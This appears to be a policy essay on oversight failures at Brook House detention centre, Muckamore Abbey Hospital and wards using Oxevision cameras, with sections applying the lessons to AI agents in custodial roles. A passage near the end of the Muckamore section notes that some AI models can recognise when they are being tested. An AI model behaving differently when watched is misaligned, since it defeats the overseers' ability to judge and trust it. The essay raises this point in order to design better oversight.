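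Doctors at Brook House wrote no suicide-risk reports in 2017 or the four years after. The Brook House Inquiry's *Reports by a medical practitioner* takes this figure from Home Office statistics, so officials could have noticed. Between April and September 2017, doctors wrote only five general health reports. They wrote many more about torture, but the inquiry's medical expert considered about three quarters of these inadequate. Some left out whether continued detention would do harm, which was the main point of writing them.

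Staff habitually used a different form, Part C, which was meant for matters such as a fight between two detained people. A Part C form does not require anyone to carry out a review. Staff sent nine of them about D1914, a man with a serious heart condition who had attempted suicide, and none led to a review of his detention. One of the doctors argued that Part C got a faster response from the Home Office, but the Brook House Inquiry found no evidence for this.

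So information about vulnerable people did reach the Home Office, but in a form that it could lawfully ignore.

### Who could approve segregation

Two other rules allow staff to isolate someone. Rule 40 lets them keep a person apart from the others for safety or security, which is called removal from association. Rule 42 lets them temporarily confine someone who is violent or disruptive. In a contractor-run centre, the home secretary, in practice a Home Office official, must authorise either measure. The contractor's manager may do so only in an urgent case and must then tell the Home Office as soon as possible.

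That is a fairly clear allocation of authority, but Eves found that staff at Brook House, including senior staff, did not understand when they could use the rules or who could approve it. She also saw evidence that managers claimed cases were urgent when they had time to ask for approval. The exception for urgent cases was a weak point because the person who wanted to avoid asking for approval also judged whether the case was urgent. The Brook House Inquiry's *3 June 2017* describes a man whom staff segregated about four hours after an incident in the computer room. The inquiry thought they were probably responding to his earlier behaviour, not to any continuing danger. Staff also segregated people for convenience before a flight, and used isolation to manage mental illness.

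The rules at Brook House were adequate, but staff did not know them, which left authority ambiguous. Authority was also ambiguous at Abu Ghraib, but there the cause was bad orders. The cause made little difference to the people detained.

### Colleagues reviewing colleagues

Officers who used force had to write reports, and G4S managers were supposed to review these along with any footage. On 23 May 2017 a manager, Steven Dix, gave a man known as D1978 "one last chance" to walk out of his cell. D1978 had been complying, but officers with shields then rushed in while Dix said "no, no, no" to them. Dix wrote that force was necessary because D1978 was not complying, and said afterwards that the man had started to "encroach" on him. Eves concluded in the Brook House Inquiry's *Concerning themes* that Dix lied. A reviewer who compared the video with his statement would probably have noticed the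 discrepancy, but nobody compared them properly. By the time she reported, Dix had become an assistant director of Brook House.

Reviewers also missed a known danger. Handcuffing a seated person's hands behind their back can stop them breathing. Jimmy Mubenga died in 2010 after G4S officers restrained him, and the national training manual later dropped the technique. Officers at Brook House used it on four men between March and June 2017. The Home Office's Professional Standards Unit, which investigated serious complaints, also missed the danger.

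In the vast majority of cases, officers gave "good order and discipline" as their reason for using force. The rules on force did not include this ground, which is so broad that a reviewer could hardly ever have proved it wrong.

The complaints process also worked poorly. Many detained people did not complain because they feared reprisals or damage to their immigration case, or did not speak enough English. G4S handled complaints about minor misconduct itself, sometimes through managers who had been the subject of several complaints, and found most of them unsubstantiated. Under its contract, G4S lost money whenever it upheld a complaint, which Kate Eves, the inquiry's chair, called a financial incentive to reject them.

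Staff could report colleagues through a whistleblowing scheme called Speak Out. Someone wrote "snitches" and "don't be a rat" on its posters, and management left the defaced posters up for months.

### Each watcher relied on another

The Home Office had a team inside Brook House that spent much of its time serving immigration papers. Its target for contract monitoring was seven hours a week, which its manager said mostly meant attending meetings. She also told the Brook House Inquiry that the team had no duty to report on people's general welfare, and that she expected outside monitors to do this.

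The main outside monitor was the Independent Monitoring Board, a group of volunteers who visited at least once a week. Board members often raised concerns, but Eves found them too sympathetic to G4S and the Home Office. Professional inspectors from HM Inspectorate of Prisons came much less often, and their 2016 report was too positive about how G4S supervised the use of force. Neither the board nor the inspectorate could force the Home Office or G4S to make changes; they could only try to persuade them.

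Eves was not surprised that the monitors missed the abuse, since officers would have hidden it from them. That is a fair explanation for their missing the assault on D1527, but the posters and the absence of suicide-risk reports were not hidden.

Eves rejected the claim, made by both G4S and the Home Office, that a small minority of staff were mainly to blame, which resembled what President Bush had said of Abu Ghraib. The best reason to agree with her is that doctors went five years without reporting a single suicidal patient under the rule written for that purpose. A few violent officers cannot explain that failure, even if they could explain the assaults.

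### What happened to the 33 recommendations

The inquiry cost about £20 million. Eves made 33 recommendations and asked for a published response to each within six months. The UK government replied in March 2024, but grouped its answer under ten themes. It accepted the "broad thrust" of her recommendations and rejected the most ambitious, a 28-day limit on detention. Eves told reporters that she could not tell whether the government had accepted 28 of the 33. Meanwhile, Home Office lawyers were arguing in a court case that her recommendations were "not binding" and that she had no legal qualifications, according to documents described by the East Anglian Daily Times, although the government had known about her qualifications when it appointed her.

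D1914 and others asked the High Court to rule that this response was unlawful. They argued that the duty to investigate inhuman treatment includes a duty to act on the findings. The court disagreed in July 2025. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Press Summary*, recommendations are not directions, and neither human rights law nor the Inquiries Act obliges a minister to carry them out. The judges added that the home secretary had in any case done enough or was in the process of doing so. They also criticised the inquiry, reasonably, for not seriously considering what immigration control requires, such as preventing people from absconding.

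In a May 2025 letter that was before the court, a minister said that the government had accepted 30 recommendations at least in part, had "met and closed" 20 of them, and would finish the rest by that summer. The Home Office was assessing its own performance, so its account deserves some of the suspicion that Eves applied to G4S's. A department can also close a recommendation to issue an instruction just by issuing it, even if nobody follows it.

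The volunteers' next report, the Independent Monitoring Boards' *National Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, was less encouraging. It covers every immigration detention site in the country. Board members saw staff using force for convenience and isolating people more often. One man at Heathrow spent eight nights in a separation unit before his removal. Some people waited a month for a Rule 35 appointment, and backlogs sometimes exceeded 100 cases. At one centre, only 10 per cent of findings that detention would harm someone's health led to release, down from an earlier average of 25 to 30 per cent. Detained people at Brook House told the board that they could go to hospital only if they agreed to handcuffs.

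The boards also had trouble getting records and footage that the law entitles them to see. The Ministry of Justice now plans to merge them with the prisons inspectorate.

Some things improved. Doctors held extra Rule 35 sessions at the Gatwick centres late in the year, and Serco, the company that replaced G4S, was dealing with staff misconduct more firmly. The boards' observations come from many places and mostly lack rates, so they aren't enough to tell whether Brook House is better than it was in 2017, but they show that several of the safeguards Eves examined were still failing eight years later.

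### Contracts and records for AI agents

An operator that hires a company's AI agent for custodial work will also write a contract with performance measures. Measures of speed, cost and hours of service are easy to write. If none of the measures cover wrongful segregation or excessive force, the company can meet its targets while its agent does both. If the company counts its own failures, it will probably find few.

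An agent that wrote up incidents from staff notes would have tidied up Buss's entry but kept its false account. It would need a source that the staff involved did not control, such as video. Checking records against each other is a more promising use of an agent and needs no coercive power. Even a simple program could have flagged that a centre with 60 acts of self-harm had sent no suicide-risk reports, although an official would still have had to act on the warning.

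Software could also block a segregation from being recorded as approved until a named Home Office official agrees to it. An agent that could still invoke the urgency exception alone would have as much unchecked discretion as G4S's managers had, so a person outside the contractor should have to confirm each urgent case within a short, fixed time.

Replacing officers with machines would also mean that a wing run mostly by software had fewer junior staff on shift who might discover abuse. Joseph Darby at Abu Ghraib and Callum Tulley at Brook House were both junior staff who learned of the abuse because they worked there.

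## Muckamore Abbey: over a hundred inspections and cameras nobody watched

Cameras at Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland recorded staff assaulting patients, but nobody in charge looked at the footage until 2017. The hospital, about 20 miles from Belfast, was for people with learning disabilities and autistic people, most of whom could not speak. The Belfast Health and Social Care Trust, a public body, had run it since 2007.

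A statutory inquiry chaired by Tom Kark, a barrister, published its report on 18 June 2026. The panel heard from 235 witnesses and made 106 recommendations, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). The panel found that a minority of staff had abused and systematically bullied patients. Official inspectors had visited the hospital more than 100 times between 2009 and 2019 without discovering this.

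### Restraint, seclusion and sedation

Relatives told the panel about bruises, grip marks, black eyes and broken bones. Staff often blamed these on self-harm, falls or fights between patients. Kark said in the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address Introducing the Report* (2026) that these explanations were sometimes true, but by no means always. The footage showed staff dragging, pushing and roughly handling patients. A man who reviewed it told BBC News that he saw people "kicked, trailed by their legs down corridors and thrown into a seclusion room".

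Staff used seclusion to punish "bad behaviour", and nobody monitored it properly, according to Hello Rayo's *Muckamore abuse inquiry finds ‘profound and deeply troubling’ failures in care*. Staff also overused "as needed" drugs, which a doctor prescribes in advance and a nurse gives when the patient seems to need them. Visiting relatives described heavily sedated patients as "zombified". The panel accepted that these extra doses, not necessarily the patients' regular medication, might be the reason. The person who wants a patient to be quiet also judges whether the drug is necessary, a weakness similar to that of the urgency exception at Brook House.

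Kark traced much of this to a sensible policy that went wrong. The government wanted patients to leave the hospital and live in the community. The Trust expected the wards to empty, so it cut budgets, froze recruitment and closed activities that patients enjoyed. But there were too few places in the community, and many people who left had to come back. Patients spent their days on understaffed wards with little to do and became distressed, and staff responded with more restraint, seclusion and sedation. This explains the reliance on seclusion much better than it explains assaults such as kicking a patient.

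Patients who could not speak were most at risk because the only written accounts of their injuries came from staff. When relatives complained, investigators often reached no conclusion because they had no evidence to challenge the staff's account. Many relatives did not complain, fearing that staff would retaliate against the patient. Some patients became afraid to go back after a visit home, according to the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Easy Read Version of Executive Summary*, but staff could easily attribute that fear to something else.

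### A regulator with good access

The inspectors came from the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority (RQIA), which oversees health and social care in Northern Ireland. RQIA's *Closing Submissions on Behalf of the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority* (2025) describes their powers to enter the hospital, copy its records, demand information from the Trust and interview detained patients in private. On paper, these powers are close to those of an ideal independent monitor.

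RQIA had less power to make the hospital change. Its strongest direct power was to issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for meeting minimum standards. It could recommend that the health department take special measures, but it could not restrict the hospital's activities or close it, as it could with a service it registers. Even officials found the arrangement confusing. A 2020 review of the hospital's leadership wrongly called RQIA the hospital's regulator three times, according to The Detail's *Muckamore report falsely cites RQIA as regulator of hospital* (2020).

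The inspections found staff shortages, weak safeguarding and too much use of restrictive practices, but they never found staff abusing patients. An inspector named Alan Guthrie visited one of the men's wards on 13 July 2017 after an anonymous call, about two months before the footage led to a major investigation. He told the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry (2024) that he had never witnessed any abuse.

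### Why the inspections missed the abuse

Guthrie described asking patients about restraint, questioning staff about it and reading the incident reports. But the panel concluded that RQIA's inspections relied heavily on documents, many of them written by the staff under inspection. Questioning staff does not help much either, since a nurse who locks patients up as a punishment may still describe the seclusion policy perfectly.

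In the early years, wards also assessed themselves before each visit. Wendy McGregor, who inspected for RQIA from 2013 and is now an assistant director there, said most of these assessments were too favourable, including on restrictive practices. RQIA dropped them when it moved to unannounced visits, because asking for one would have warned the ward that inspectors were coming.

Relatives could have corrected the paperwork, but inspectors mostly reached them through ward staff, who gave out the leaflets and questionnaires and telephoned families during inspections. McGregor suspected that staff did not contact everyone. Inspectors also tried staying into the evening to meet visitors, but they met no more relatives that way, so obstruction by staff cannot fully explain why they did not reach more families. RQIA did not start asking for relatives' contact details until 2023.

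Visits were also short. Guthrie spent about two and a half days on a ward for a full inspection. At a hypothetical rate of one hour in every 200 including an assault that an inspector could see, someone who watched for 20 hours would have about a 10 per cent chance of witnessing one. But the inquiry's lawyers counted 36 inspections of five wards between 2013 and 2020, and over 36 such visits the chance of witnessing at least one assault would be about 97 per cent. Inspectors spent many of their hours reading, but the calculation suggests that short visits alone do not explain why every inspection missed the abuse.

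A better explanation is that staff behaved differently in front of inspectors. Professor Glynis Murphy, a panel member, pointed out to Guthrie that even an unannounced inspector has to knock on the door and say who they are. Guthrie agreed that this was "a big issue". Full inspections became unannounced in April 2015, but Guthrie said he had found nothing on them that he had not seen before. An unannounced visit prevents a ward from tidying its files in advance, but staff need only a few seconds' warning to stop hitting someone.

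RQIA later varied the times of its inspections because it knew abuse had happened outside normal working hours. In 2019 Guthrie walked onto a ward at three in the morning, but the staff already knew inspectors were at the hospital for the week.

The cameras could have shown RQIA what the wards were like when no inspector was present. Guthrie remembered seeing at least one but could not recall asking about it. CCTV was not part of the inspection method, so he "just carried on". The panel found that RQIA had the legal power to view footage but did not do so, even after the Trust and the police had watched it and raised serious concerns. Instead, RQIA checked the hospital's procedures for using CCTV. McGregor said that RQIA had not gone through the recordings to find out what its own inspectors had missed.

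RQIA argued in its defence that an inspection is only a "snapshot" and cannot replace good management. It also had a small budget, and for a time only four inspectors covered mental health and learning disability wards across Northern Ireland. These points are fair, but an inspectorate that knows its visits are snapshots has more reason to look at continuous recordings.

### How the pattern disappeared on the way to the board

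Violence between patients and the use of seclusion both rose from 2011. Managers dealt with the incidents one at a time and attributed the increase in violence to better reporting. That was a reasonable first guess, since better reporting does raise the count, but they could have tested it against a measure that does not depend on staff filling in forms, such as the number of patients who needed an X-ray.

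Kark thought this failure to act let some staff slide into the *normalisation of deviance*, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. People depart from a standard, nothing terrible seems to follow, and the departure becomes the new standard. At Muckamore, poor practice led to worse until many staff ignored mistreatment. Newcomers are more likely to notice what regular staff have come to accept. McGregor had worked in an area whose equivalent hospital had closed, and when she began inspecting Muckamore she was shocked to find people who had lived there so long that it was their home address.

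The best chance to stop the abuse came in November 2012, when a manager from the Priory Group, a private care company, phoned RQIA about assaults and degrading treatment on a ward called Ennis. RQIA met the Trust and the police the next day, and three staff were soon suspended. Over the next 15 months RQIA made five unannounced inspections, the last after Ennis had merged with another ward, and issued more than 30 recommendations. The safeguarding investigation could not reach a conclusion about the allegations. In January 2014 inspectors noted that the ward had met every recommendation from the previous May.

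RQIA had acted promptly, and it cited this history as proof. But the investigators wanted to know which individuals were guilty and whether one ward was improving. Kark criticises them for not considering whether the allegations pointed to something wrong across the hospital. Dennis Thompson advises describing a harm narrowly so that somebody can be held responsible for it, but an investigator who looks only for the culprits on Ennis has no reason to check other wards.

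RQIA's method had the same limitation. According to Long's *Second Statement* (2024), until 2019 every RQIA inspection of Muckamore covered a single ward. Inspectors sent their recommendations to ward managers, who could rewrite a care plan but could not hire nurses. Once inspectors looked at the whole site, they had the evidence to issue improvement notices against the Trust, but by then the police had been investigating for well over a year.

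Families' complaints often stayed on the ward, so the Trust did not know how many there were. Incident reports did reach the Trust, but it combined Muckamore's figures with those from its other services, which hid the problem. Suppose a trust has 20 sites with 50 incidents a month each. If incidents at one site double, the total rises by only 5 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,050. If each of the other sites has three fewer that month, the total falls to 993, and the board sees an improvement.

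Each level of management kept a risk register, a list of dangers rated by seriousness. The hospital rated its staff shortage red, but the shortage never reached the corporate register, as Elaine Maxwell, another panel member, pointed out while questioning McGregor. The panel found that managers often downgraded or removed Muckamore's risks as they passed them up to the next level, even when conditions were getting worse. Each downgrade may have seemed defensible, since a shortage that endangers one hospital is a small part of a large organisation's problems. McGregor said that inspectors followed such decisions as far as the directorate, a level below the board, but not necessarily to the board's assurance committee.

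The board repeatedly reassured itself that care was safe without asking for supporting data. The reports it received described policies and committees more than what happened to patients. Visits from senior people did not make up for this. One senior manager told the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry (2024) that he was at the hospital about once a week, but mostly to meet other managers.

To make such a board easier to hold to account, Kark proposes a new criminal offence. If an employee deliberately harmed a patient, the organisation would be guilty unless it could show that it had taken all reasonable and practical steps to prevent the harm. That would give directors a strong reason to look beyond their summaries. Northern Ireland's health minister has not committed himself to the proposal. His department would first take time to consider the recommendations, according to the Department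 of Health's *Health Minister welcomes Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry final report*.

### The footage

In 2017 managers looked at the CCTV recordings after someone reported a problem. By September the recordings had set off a major safeguarding investigation, according to the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Transcript for Monday 10 March 2025* (2025). BBC News reported that staff had thought the cameras were off. This helps to explain why the footage revealed so much, because staff had not changed their behaviour as they would for an inspector.

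Hundreds of thousands of hours of footage showed 1,500 crimes on one ward alone. The panel called the footage "essential in revealing the truth", according to the Irish Examiner's *'Profound and deeply troubling' failures in care of vulnerable people at hospital*. The footage confirmed that families had been right to doubt what staff told them about injuries. By June 2026 police had reported 124 people to prosecutors, according to the PSNI's *Statement following Muckamore Public Inquiry* (2026), and some prosecutions were still going on.

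The Trust handled the review of the footage badly, giving the job to its own adult protection officers without sensible procedures or enough support. Many hospital staff reviled the officers, who ended up isolated, for doing this work. As the officers identified more suspects, the Trust suspended so many people that it had to fill the wards with agency workers, most of whom lacked training in learning disability. Patients therefore remained at risk after the discovery. The expert reviewers for the 2018 report *A Way to Go* watched just 20 minutes of the footage, according to the families' lawyers in *AFM SPFM Closing Submission* (2025).

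The inquiry recommended that people outside a setting oversee and analyse the footage recorded there. The officers' experience supports this, because outsiders do not have to work alongside the people they accuse. Managers who fear a scandal would also have less control over which hours anyone watches. But outsiders may not know whether a hold was part of a patient's care plan, so they need the ward's records too.

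Cameras also invade the privacy of people who cannot leave and may be unable to object. The inquiry recommends that every facility consider using them and consult families, but would allow them in private areas only when that is in the patient's best interests. Abuse could then go unrecorded, because staff who know that someone is watching the corridor may take a patient into the bathroom.

### Reading an AI agent's records

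Muckamore had recordings, incident forms and complaints, but they protected nobody while they went unreviewed or stayed in separate files. An AI agent's logs would be no more useful if they were handled the same way. Before giving an agent custodial functions, an operator should therefore name an outsider to read its logs, and give that person the time to do so and the authority to act.

Random review is inefficient. If one hour of footage in 200 shows an assault, a reviewer must watch about 600 randomly chosen hours for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A mother who noticed grip marks on a Tuesday evening could have narrowed the search to a day or two. A reviewer of an agent's logs should likewise start from events that the agent did not record, such as an injury or a relative's complaint.

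Software could do some of the inspectors' reading. Inspectors could find a trend in RQIA's database only if they already knew what to look for, and when Kark asked McGregor whether AI might help, she said it would. She wanted a system that alerted her when safeguarding concerns were rising. Such a system could also read every incident form, whereas inspectors facing a thousand or more had to take a sample. It would still treat a false report of a patient's fall as true. Products such as Oxevision already monitor patients automatically, but they may not detect what staff do to them.

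Alerts also need people to answer them. RQIA told the inquiry that a 2016 law had greatly increased the number of notifications it received about people deprived of their liberty, but that it had received no extra money to act on them. An agent that sent RQIA hundreds of accurate warnings a week would add to that backlog.

If an agent compiles the board's monthly report, it can hide a bad ward as thoroughly as the Trust did by combining its figures with those of other wards. The board should get each ward's figures along with the summary. Only a named manager should be able to lower a risk rating, and they should have to give a written reason that the board can see.

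Inspecting the agent itself raises the problem Murphy put to Guthrie, because some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. The log of an ordinary night is better evidence than a test, as long as the agent cannot edit the log or tell which nights a reviewer will check.

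## Oxevision: automated monitoring of patients in locked wards

Oxevision is a camera system that monitors psychiatric patients in their bedrooms and alerts staff to some of what it detects, whereas the cameras at Muckamore only recorded. Its maker, Oxehealth, is now called LIO. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), a statutory inquiry into deaths in mental health care in Essex, heard that about half of NHS mental health trusts use it. These trusts are the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals.

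Supporters say the system helps nurses respond to emergencies and lets them check on sleeping patients without waking them. Critics say it films people who are in no position to refuse, and that staff look at a screen when they should be going into the room.

### What the software does and what staff decide

Each bedroom has a unit fixed above the bed, between the wall and the ceiling, with an infrared-sensitive camera and infrared lights. Software locates the patient in the room and notifies staff of certain movements.

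Elspeth Devanney, a nursing director at the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys trust in northern England, told the Lampard Inquiry how staff take a patient's pulse and breathing rate. A nurse stands outside the bedroom door with a tablet and selects the room, which brings up a live picture of the patient. The nurse confirms that the patient is still and that the coloured blobs on the screen all fall on the patient's body. The software then displays the two rates, and the nurse saves them.

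| Task | What the software does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Location and movement | Detects them and sends a notification | Decide whether to go to the room |
| Pulse and breathing | Estimates both rates from the video | Start the reading, check the picture, save the result |
| Changes in pulse or breathing | Charts the trend but sends no alert | Look at the chart |
| Live video | Shows the room on a tablet or office monitor | Open the picture to take a reading |
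| Stored video | Keeps recordings | Ask for them when reviewing an incident |

On the five-level scale of AI functions, Oxevision watches and alerts, which leaves any coercion to staff. It is not an AI agent.

Devanney confirmed that the system does not raise an alarm if a patient's breathing slows (third row of the table), though a relative who hears that a camera measures breathing will probably assume that it does. The inquiry's lawyer also understood that the system can measure only 8 to 39 breaths a minute and a pulse of 50 to 130. Devanney's trust may use it when staff cannot examine patients by hand, either in seclusion or after an injection to sedate them quickly. If those limits are right, a sedated patient taking six breaths a minute would be outside the system's range. A failed reading would give a nurse good reason to go in, but nothing would prompt the nurse to take one.

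Two Oxford statisticians told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that, within its range, Oxevision can match measurements that staff take on the ward. But the patient has to be still, and tattoos can interfere. The tests covered only a limited range of skin tones, and the studies of psychiatric patients did not report skin tone.

### Checks made by tablet

The inquiry, chaired by Kate Lampard, is examining more than 2,000 deaths, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). It covers psychiatric inpatients under NHS care in Essex from 2000 to 2023. Much of the evidence concerns one trust, Essex Partnership, which has admitted failing to cooperate properly with the inquiry. In July 2026 its former chief executive promised to meet future deadlines. About two weeks later, Lampard had to use her section 21 power to get evidence from the trust.

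Staff on psychiatric wards must check on each patient at set intervals, and more often when the risk is higher. Trusts that use Oxevision generally tell staff that it does not replace these checks. But Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant in Essex, told the Lampard Inquiry that she had used it for "level 2" observations, the intermittent checks for patients at raised risk. One of these patients was Adam Steel. Her only training had been a demonstration by another assistant, and she did not recall receiving the trust's written procedure.

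Switzer's account is credible because it was against her own interest. Computer records also show staff departing from the rules elsewhere. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys meant its staff to use Oxevision at night, but usage reports from 2024 showed that they also used it during the day. Devanney said this would not happen now.

The most likely reason is short staffing. Brian O'Donnell, who worked for the Essex trust, said there was sometimes not enough time to check every patient as often as required. For a worker who has fallen behind, a tablet showing all the bedrooms is an obvious way to catch up, regardless of the written procedure.

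Staff may also ignore the alerts. Dawn Low, who worked shifts on an Essex ward, remembered that "the noise was constant" and that colleagues carried on regardless. This is a predictable response to frequent alarms. On a hypothetical ward with 20 bedrooms and five alerts per room each night, staff would hear about 3,000 alerts a month. If only one of them signalled an emergency, a worker who ignored every alert would miss that emergency but be right about the other 2,999.

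Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who advised the inquiry, said the system works only if someone is assigned to carry the device and respond to it. In her experience this added work instead of saving time, although it showed staff what was happening in bedrooms when they were elsewhere.

Campaigners go further and say that some patients died because staff relied on the cameras, as Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports. To establish that, the inquiry would need to show in each case that staff missed a check because of Oxevision, and that a proper check would probably have saved the patient. Wards also missed checks and falsified observation records when cameras played no part. But Archibald also saw no direct link between Oxevision and better care in any of the cases she reviewed.

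### Consent from people who cannot leave

Trusts have very different rules about consent. The table draws on the July hearings and the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), which covers four trusts outside Essex.

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Camera off until the patient agrees; staff may overrule a patient who lacks capacity to decide |
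| Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys | Some inpatient wards | Camera on unless the patient opts out; staff may overrule the patient |
| East London | Seclusion areas only, on 13 wards | Not always sought |
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and crisis assessment suites | Camera on by default |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Not sought when it was in use |
| Leicestershire | Nowhere, after a pilot | Not applicable |

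An opt-out rule treats silence as consent, which is a poor test on a psychiatric ward. A newly admitted patient may be too ill or too heavily sedated to take in a poster about the camera. Hat Porter, a researcher who represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told the inquiry that the promotional language was also opaque, for example in calling the camera an "optical sensor". Patients who understand may still worry that objecting will make them look uncooperative to the people who decide when they can go home.

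An opt-in rule stops staff from treating silence as consent, but it doesn't remove that pressure. North East London had an opt-in rule for bedrooms by October 2023, yet its 2025 review found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Asking is still much better than presuming consent, because a patient who says no stays off camera unless staff formally overrule them.

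Consent is weakest in seclusion, where staff have already taken away most of a patient's freedom. East London argues that people in seclusion are often too distressed for a meaningful discussion, and that waiting for one could delay safety monitoring. That is a reasonable argument for the first hour or so, but it does not justify having no standard process for asking once the patient is calmer. If a patient in seclusion at East London objects to the camera, the clinical team discusses the objection, and the patient can opt out only if the clinicians agree.

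The most extreme case was at South London and Maudsley, where one woman, known as Patient A, had a whole ward to herself because staff kept her apart from other patients. Every area of the ward had Oxevision for about three years, so she had no unmonitored room to go to. The trust did not ask for her consent, but decided under mental capacity law that monitoring was in her best interests because it let staff measure her vital signs without risk to themselves.

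### Does it make patients safer?

The Oxford statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry, 15 of them about results on mental health wards. They found "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision there. None of the papers was a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers choose at random which wards or patients get the system.

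Most of the studies compared the same ward before and after installation. One followed 31 patients on a men's intensive care ward with 12 monitored bedrooms, for a year before and a year after. Assaults and the use of rapid sedation fell, but the drop in assaults in bedrooms, where the cameras were, was not statistically significant. Another reported fewer night-time falls on two dementia wards. With this study design, a new manager or an unusually calm group of patients could produce the same results.

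One study with a comparison group reported that self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44 per cent on two wards with Oxevision, relative to wards without it. On the Oxevision wards themselves, it fell by only 22 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The rest of the effect came from an unexplained rise in self-harm on the comparison wards.

That rise accounts for much of the 44 per cent figure. If the Oxevision wards had 100 incidents before installation, they had 78 afterwards. If 78 is 44 per cent below the number predicted from the comparison wards, that number is about 139, so self-harm on the comparison wards must have risen by about 39 per cent. If this had happened on dozens of similar wards, it would be good evidence that Oxevision had prevented a rise. With only a few wards, one or two very unwell patients could account for the comparison wards' increase.

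A larger analysis, published in 2026, combined incident data from six trusts and reported a "promising association" with fewer safety incidents. Pooling the data does not remove the faults of the original before-and-after comparisons. A journal had retracted an earlier version because the conflict-of-interest section did not say that some authors worked for Oxehealth. Those authors had named their employer elsewhere in the paper, but the reviewers were not shown authors' names or affiliations. The lead author objected to the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

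Two independent reviews reached conclusions similar to the statisticians'. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues examined 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards, judged them too different to combine, and found insufficient evidence that the technology improved safety or cut costs. The research firm SQW, working for the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, rated some of the studies as moderate or low quality. It also noted that much of the evidence came from organisations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it. Few studies asked patients what being monitored was like.

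Oxehealth's barrister, Fiona Scolding, pointed out that doctors often rely on observational studies and that companies commonly fund research on their own products. Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed, and had noticed no systematic bias in the results. Scolding also suggested that a randomised trial might be unethical, since it would deny some patients a useful treatment, but no one had shown that the treatment was useful. Donnelly said that a trial was possible, and one of the retracted papers had called for a trial that randomised whole wards.

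Oxevision may well have helped in particular emergencies, but we cannot tell from the studies how often it did, or whether those benefits outweigh the loss of any checks that staff no longer make in person.

### Savings that depend on fewer observations

In its 2019 business case, which names Oxehealth as a co-author, Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys hoped to improve safety and save staff time. It expected to spend less on agency and temporary staff because patients would need fewer "enhanced observations", in which staff watch someone more closely than usual. But witnesses repeatedly told the inquiry that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observations, the most intensive kind.

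These positions are compatible if the system prevents enough incidents that fewer patients need close watching. The evidence that it does is very weak. An economic model of intensive care wards, which Oxehealth funded, estimated savings of about £72,000 a year for an average ward. The model assumed that one-to-one observation hours would fall by 7 per cent, but the underlying data were also consistent with a 41 per cent increase. When the researchers kept only the statistically significant effects, the estimated saving fell to £1,140.

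In a similar model of ordinary adult wards, the savings disappeared under the same test. A journal retracted a third economic paper in July 2026, partly because its authors had not seen all the clinical data behind it.

The larger danger is that, once a trust has bought the system, a manager whose budget already assumes fewer observation hours has a reason to cut them, whether or not patients have become safer.

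### Different decisions on the same evidence

Oxford Health has used Oxevision since 2017 and kept expanding its use. The trust reports generally positive feedback from staff and patients, but its analysis of benefits was limited because it had lost access to some of its clinical systems. The trust had also complained in an early internal report that the supplier needed to be more open, and it once suspended the system until it got assurances about governance and security.

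North East London moved in the opposite direction. It had installed Oxevision in bedrooms on 13 wards by mid-2024 and was considering another four-year contract when it asked an internal group to review the system. The review, finished in July 2025, recommended removing it from all bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere. Besides the doubts about consent, the reviewers found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and were concerned about its safety and its effect on relationships between patients and staff.

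The trust followed only part of the recommendation. A further paper in January 2026 proposed keeping Oxevision in seclusion rooms and in the suites where staff assess people brought in by police during a mental health crisis. It remains on by default there. The case for remote readings is strongest in seclusion, because entering the room can be dangerous, but patients in these rooms and suites also have the least say.

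Leicestershire piloted the system and decided against it, mainly because evidence was lacking and it already had other technology for some of the same purposes. That seems the soundest decision for bedrooms, where a camera is a serious intrusion and the burden of proof should fall on those who want it. Oxford Health's choice is easier to defend because its rule is opt-in rather than opt-out. South London's withdrawal is little evidence for or against the system, because it stopped only when Patient A left and the seclusion room closed.

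### The wait for a national decision

NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to trusts about such systems in September 2023. In response, East London reviewed its use and concluded that it complied with its own rules. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), Stop Oxevision accuses national bodies of passing responsibility to one another for years. According to the group, NHS England referred ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission only after unpaid campaigners had reviewed trusts' practices. Stop Oxevision wants the system banned, so it is not neutral, but its complaint resembles what happened at Brook House, where each monitor expected another to act.

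Lampard brought the subject forward because current patients might be at risk, and held a hearing on possible interim recommendations in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026), lawyers for bereaved families asked her on 20 October to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, while its maker said the system had helped staff respond to safety incidents.

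Trusts would not have to follow such a recommendation, and whether reliance on the system contributed to particular deaths is for the inquiry to decide in its final conclusions. Even if the inquiry finds that it did, people could still disagree about whether other trusts could use the system safely with more staff and better training.

### If an AI agent did the watching

An AI agent could take over more of this work, for example by choosing which alerts to pass on and filling in the observation record. Filtering would reduce unnecessary alerts, but each remaining alert would still need a named person on shift with time to respond. If that person did not answer within a minute or two, the agent should call someone else. The operator should include the named person's wages in the cost of the system.

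Zoe Bunting, who worked on the Essex wards, thought Oxevision's one clear benefit was that it gave staff less opportunity to write up observations afterwards. But an automatic timestamp proves only that someone took a reading, and the patient may not have spoken to anyone all night. An agent should therefore record checking a screen and visiting the room as separate events, and should never mark a required visit as done because the video looked normal.

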